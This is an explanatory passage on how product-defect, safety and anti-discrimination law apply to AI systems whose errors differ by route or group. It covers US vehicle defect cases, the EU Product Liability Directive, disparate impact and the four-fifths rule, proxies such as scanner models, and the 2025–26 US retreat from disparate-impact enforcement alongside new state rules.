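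Courts have treated whether a defect exists and whether it creates an unreasonable risk as separate questions. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered wheels that had broken on General Motors pickup trucks, often after owners had overloaded the trucks with camper bodies. General Motors blamed the owners. The court ruled that a vehicle has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes foreseeable misuse. A significant number need only be more than trivial, and what counts as significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety.

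A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss a failure just because it happens only under one kind of use. In 1977 the same court held that a defect that could cause sudden engine fires was related to safety because some fires were certain to occur in the future. A severe hazard can thus create an unreasonable risk even when it affects few vehicles.

Neither ruling explains how to calculate a failure rate for driving software in fog. Ten failures in a million drives is a rate of 0.001%, but if only 1,000 of those drives were in fog and all ten failures happened there, the rate in fog is 1%. NHTSA may have to address this problem in its investigation of Tesla. The defect law does not mention subgroup testing, although a vehicle standard can require it. For example, NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking specifies pedestrian tests in both daylight and darkness.

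### When a known fault makes a product defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive concerns compensation after harm has occurred. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* explains that the directive treats software and AI systems as products and imposes liability without fault, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses from a chatbot's bad answers.

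The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to adopt it in national law. By September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and 12 other countries had prepared drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the existing national law.

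A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. An AI tool could therefore be defective because of how it behaves with one scanner, even if it works well on average.

Suppose a supplier learns that its cancer-detection tool misses many tumours on one manufacturer's scanners after they are upgraded. It could send hospitals a corrected version or a warning but does neither, and a patient's cancer goes untreated for a year. If the defect resulted from an update under the supplier's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, the supplier can't escape liability merely because the tool worked when the hospital bought it. It would have a better defence if its instructions had clearly excluded those scanners, or if earlier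 treatment would have made no difference. Releasing an improved version does not by itself make the old one defective.

The patient also has to show that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult with complex software. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* explains that the directive therefore gives claimants rights to evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances. If a supplier fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that a business group has asked the Commission to clarify the presumptions, because countries may apply them differently.

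A supplier gains little legal protection by not comparing error rates between scanners, even though the results could be used against it in court. Liability doesn't depend on whether the supplier knew about the defect. Where national law allows a defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, courts judge that by the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, which is easily enough to compare error rates between two scanners.

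## How does a legal finding of discrimination differ from a safety finding?

A legal finding of discrimination is a conclusion that a person or body treated people unlawfully with respect to a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. A hospital that finds its AI tool misses more cancers on one scanner has found a possible danger. This is not a finding of discrimination, because patients who use the same scanner are not a protected group, and neither are customers whose requests go to the same server pool. The same fault can raise both issues if most of the people who depend on that scanner belong to one ethnic group.

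### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is a woman discriminates intentionally. Disparate impact is a separate theory, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the employer did not intend the harm.

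The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because the law also covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" (quoted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*). The company's intentions were less clear than the lower courts' finding suggests. It had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office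 of Legal Counsel.

In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that claimants must identify the specific practice that causes a disparity and disprove the employer's justification for it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required employers to prove their justification instead. The table applies the 1991 rules to an invented employer that uses AI to score the fluency of recorded job interviews.

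| What someone must show | Who must show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A protected characteristic | Claimant | National origin |
| A particular practice | Claimant | Rejecting applicants below a fluency score |
| A disproportionate effect caused by the practice | Claimant | 36% of Hispanic applicants pass, against 60% of others |
| A link to the job and business necessity | Employer | Plausible for emergency call handlers, doubtful for warehouse packers |
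| An alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt | Claimant, if the employer justifies the practice | A practical test of packing orders |

If nobody can separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, the 1991 statute lets the claimant challenge the whole process as one practice. That could help someone rejected by an AI model whose reasoning even the employer can't explain.

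### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU and UK law call the equivalent theory indirect discrimination. It applies when a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. As in *Griggs*, the claimant does not have to prove intent.

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care, education, housing and other services as well as employment. EU protection against discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation mostly concerns employment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers both employment and services for most protected characteristics.

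In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a practice that differed by location. A Bulgarian electricity company, citing tampering and illegal connections, had mounted meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district but at eye level elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The court ruled that she could rely on the EU directive against racial discrimination because the practice disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company could justify the practice.

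Claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In a 2017 case about a Home Office promotion test, ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew the reason. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why. A claimant could therefore challenge an opaque AI model without working out which of its inputs was responsible.

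### How the two findings compare

| | Safety finding | Discrimination finding |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Anyone the system could harm | People with a protected characteristic |
| Comparison | Risk against an acceptable limit | One group's treatment or outcomes against another's |
| Evidence | Error rates, severity, exposure and cause | Signs of intent, or a practice that causes a disproportionate effect |
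| Main defence | The risk is acceptable | The practice is justified and no suitable alternative does less harm |
| Usual remedy | Repair, restriction, warning or recall | An order to stop the practice, a job, lost pay or damages |

A tool that misses too many bleeds in every group of patients is dangerous, even though it treats the groups alike. An employer's software may unlawfully rank women below equally qualified men without putting anyone in physical danger.

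The remedies can also conflict. If a tool is 99% accurate for one group and 90% accurate for another, its operator could close the gap by lowering the first group's accuracy to 90%. That would meet a simple requirement of equal accuracy but make the tool less safe.

### What the four-fifths rule was made for

The four-fifths rule screens hiring and promotion decisions for possible disparate impact. Four US agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the interview example, the ratio is 36% ÷ 60% = 0.6, so the agencies would have reason to look further.

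Enforcement staff used the four-fifths rule to identify differences large enough to deserve attention. The rule doesn't define discrimination, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio of 0.67 fails the rule, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio of 0.9 passes, although the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

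The rule works badly for accuracy because most useful systems are right most of the time. If accuracy is 99% for one group and 90% for another, the ratio is 90 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.91, which passes easily. But the error rates are 1% and 10%, so the second group gets ten times as many errors per case.

The rule would allow the head-scan tool described earlier to find only 76% of bleeds on one scanner model, because that is 0.8 times the 95% it finds on most scanners. On the earlier figures, the tool would then miss 480 bleeds a year on that model instead of 100, and 76 more people would die or be severely disabled.

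Counting errors instead of correct answers doesn't solve the problem. If 0.1% of letters have a formatting mistake on one route and 0.2% on another, hardly anybody would notice the difference, even though the error ratio of 0.5 looks alarming. A safety test needs a limit based on the harm that errors cause, and no fixed ratio can provide one.

Safety metrics such as accuracy gaps are just as unreliable for detecting discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool predicts managers' ratings with 90% accuracy for both men and women, but selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The tool has no accuracy gap, yet it selects women at half the rate of men, a selection ratio of 0.5. If the managers underrated women in the past, the tool may be accurate only because it repeats their judgements.

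### When a route stands in for a protected group

A proxy is a recorded property closely associated with a protected characteristic. A hospital can be a proxy for ethnicity if most of its patients come from one neighbourhood. In the invented example below, an AI tool makes errors on 15% of scans from an old scanner and 5% from a new one. Within each hospital, it works equally well for all patients.

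| | Black patients | Errors | Other patients | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with the old scanner | 1,400 | 210 | 600 | 90 |
| Hospital with the new scanner | 800 | 40 | 7,200 | 360 |
| Both hospitals | 2,200 | 250 (11.4%) | 7,800 | 450 (5.8%) |

Black patients receive wrong results about twice as often as other patients because more of them use the old scanner. An analyst who adjusts for the hospital will find no ethnic gap. This helps locate the fault, but it doesn't show that the hospitals serve Black patients equally well, because the adjustment removes that disadvantage from the comparison.

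Whether this is unlawful depends on the country and on what the hospitals did. Under the EU directive or the Equality Act, a claimant could challenge the decision to keep the old scanner in that neighbourhood. The hospitals might justify waiting a year for an expensive replacement, but they would find it much harder to justify not adjusting the tool's threshold if doing so were free and would remove most of the errors.

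Other routes can be proxies too. A chatbot that works badly in Spanish may disadvantage people by national origin, and an app that fails with screen readers will mostly affect blind users. Old phones may indicate a low income, but income is not a protected characteristic under Title VII or the Equality Act, so a lawyer would have to connect the phones to a characteristic that is protected.

Sometimes a device works differently on different people. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported that in one group of US hospital patients with apparently adequate readings, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen. An AI system that relied on those readings would inherit the error. Comparing oximeter models alone could miss it, because the error depends on both the device and the patient.

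A fault confined to one route can also, unexpectedly, affect an ethnic minority less often than other groups. In the London breast-screening study, the centre that used Siemens machines had the smaller share of Asian women, so a fault confined to those machines would have affected Asian women less often.

### Checking for proxies

An operator who finds a failing route should first compare who uses it with who uses the other routes, then compare error rates between protected groups, both overall and within each route. If a gap appears only overall, as in the hospital example, it arises because the groups use the routes at different rates. If it also appears within each route, repairing the failing route won't be enough to close it. Dividing a small route by ethnicity may leave too few cases to tell.

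Many operators don't have demographic data. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) describes several alternatives. An operator can ask people to report their own characteristics, combine its records with another dataset, or use a proxy such as zip code. It can also test a résumé scanner with made-up applicants whose names are common in different communities, without exposing real applicants. Similarly, an engineer could run the kind of paired test described earlier by sending a chatbot the same questions in two languages.

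Area data can overstate or understate an ethnic gap. If the two hospitals in the example recorded no ethnicity and compared only their neighbourhoods, they would find a gap of ten percentage points, while the actual gap between Black and other patients is 5.6 points. If the tool instead made errors for 15% of Black patients and 5% of others at both hospitals, the neighbourhood gap would be six points and the ethnic gap ten. Bogen considers such comparisons valuable for spotting patterns, but warns that they can't directly establish whether a system disadvantages Black users.

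The law also limits data collection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. The EU AI Act narrowly allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, if other data would not be adequate and they protect the sensitive data and later delete it. UK law allows some use of such data to monitor equality of opportunity. Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally stop lenders from asking about an applicant's race.

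These limits matter because someone could use a list of patients by ethnicity or disability to target them. Bogen recommends measures such as replacing names with codes, giving a separate team control of the data, and deleting it when it is no longer needed. A hospital could also have that team report only the error rates, so the engineers never see any patient's ethnicity.

In the US, one existing source of workforce data may disappear. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted in July 2026 to scrap the annual report in which employers give the demographics of their workforce. Morrissette opposed the plan in an op-ed, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (2026), during the public comment period.

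### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Most of the changes since then concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals and universities.

| Date | Department | Change |
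|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Justice | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules |
| 9 June 2026 | Justice | Issued an opinion that the EEOC's approach to Title VII is unconstitutional |
| 10 June 2026 | Transportation | Removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules |
| 1 July 2026 | Labor | Did the same |
| 23 July 2026 | Education | Did the same |
| 24 July 2026 | Health and Human Services | Did the same |

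The Interior, Commerce and Agriculture departments have made similar changes, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The program also lists a proposal by the housing department to remove disparate impact from its fair housing rules. In May 2026, fair housing groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over changes to its lending rules.

Unequal outcomes can still be evidence of intent. As Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, courts also consider the history of a decision, the events leading to it and any departure from normal procedure. If managers repeatedly moved new scanners away from a mainly Black hospital, against their own replacement policy, a court might infer intent. It would have no basis for that inference if the unequal outcomes came from a software fault that no one had noticed.

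The June 2026 opinion on Title VII keeps disparate impact in name but narrows it greatly. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that it should only be a tool for detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and sets three limits:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
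- The claimant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking its costs into account.

Under this reading, the employer in the interview example would probably win even for warehouse jobs, by arguing that fluent workers are easier to train. The practical packing test would not qualify as an alternative if it cost more than the software.

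The opinion guides the executive branch, but it can't repeal the 1991 statute, and courts don't have to follow it. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited liability under a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intent. The Court has not applied that standard to Title VII.

In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

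### Arguments for and against disparate impact

Critics argue that disparate-impact liability encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit may use race in its decisions to even out the results across groups. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

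The critics also object to the burden of proving that a test is valid. The Uniform Guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The critics argue that this burden discourages employers from trying new methods and goes far beyond what the statute requires.

Defenders reply that the law has never banned unequal outcomes as such. A claimant has to connect the disparity to a practice, and the employer can justify that practice. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the central question for any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires. She notes that AI can reject qualified people for reasons the employer can't adequately explain.

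When the Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule, a coalition of 60 civil rights and education groups said that discrimination is not always explicit, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The department said the old rule had pushed schools into "racial balancing" for fear of federal enforcement.

The defenders' case is strongest for faults in AI systems, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending or knowing it. A law that requires evidence of intent would miss most such cases. The critics' worry about quotas is also weaker when the remedy is a technical repair. Replacing the old scanner in the hospital example would help every patient who uses it, without requiring staff to treat anyone differently by race. The worry is more serious if an operator closes a gap by setting a separate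 threshold for each ethnic group.

### What remains in force

Workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact under Title VII, and HR Law Watch advises employers that claims under state and local law also remain possible. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact too. The June opinion does not address age discrimination, where the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims since 2005.

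Patients have lost more protection than workers. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI, so only the government could enforce the rules against it. The health department removed its rules in July 2026, which leaves people with such claims against hospitals "effectively without recourse under Title VI", according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people. The change applies only to Title VI and did not alter a separate 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act on decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. That rule includes a duty to look for risky tools, but the duty doesn't clearly cover a tool whose errors depend on the scanner, even if the scanner is a close proxy for ethnicity.

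Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Two states also have new rules specifically on automated decisions.

California's employment rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the systems' data for at least four years (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). The rules cover unintended disparate impact and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. An employer could therefore break them by screening applicants on a property that stands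 in for ethnicity.

The California rules don't require employers to test for bias. But Fox Rothschild's *Employment discrimination using AI is still discrimination* (2025) explains that a claim or defence under them can draw on the quality, scope and results of an employer's testing, or on the fact that it did none. An employer that avoids testing so as not to create damaging evidence may therefore have the lack of testing used against it.

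Colorado's new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that the state never implemented. It covers AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person who receives an adverse decision can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. According to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, developers and deployers can be liable under existing discrimination law in proportion to their fault, but the act gives individuals no new right to sue.

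Some duties in Colorado's act would also help a safety tester. Developers must tell deployers about known limitations and updates likely to affect performance, and must keep records of software versions for three years. Such records would make a failure like the lung-nodule one easier to trace. But the act doesn't require companies to compare error rates between routes.

The detailed rules for the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act were still in draft in late October 2026. The state has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least 12 months to comply.

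California also has privacy rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, whereas Colorado's act also covers systems that only assist with one. A hiring tool can be exempt from California's opt-out requirement if it works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate, which gives employers another reason to test it.

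The federal changes to disparate impact don't alter any safety duty. The rules on faulty medical devices and vehicles come from other statutes and protect people whatever their race or sex. If the old scanner in the example contributes to a patient's death, the hospital still has to report the death, even if no court would find discrimination. In the EU, a discrimination finding and a safety finding can trigger the same duty, because serious incidents under the AI Act include breaches of discrimination law.
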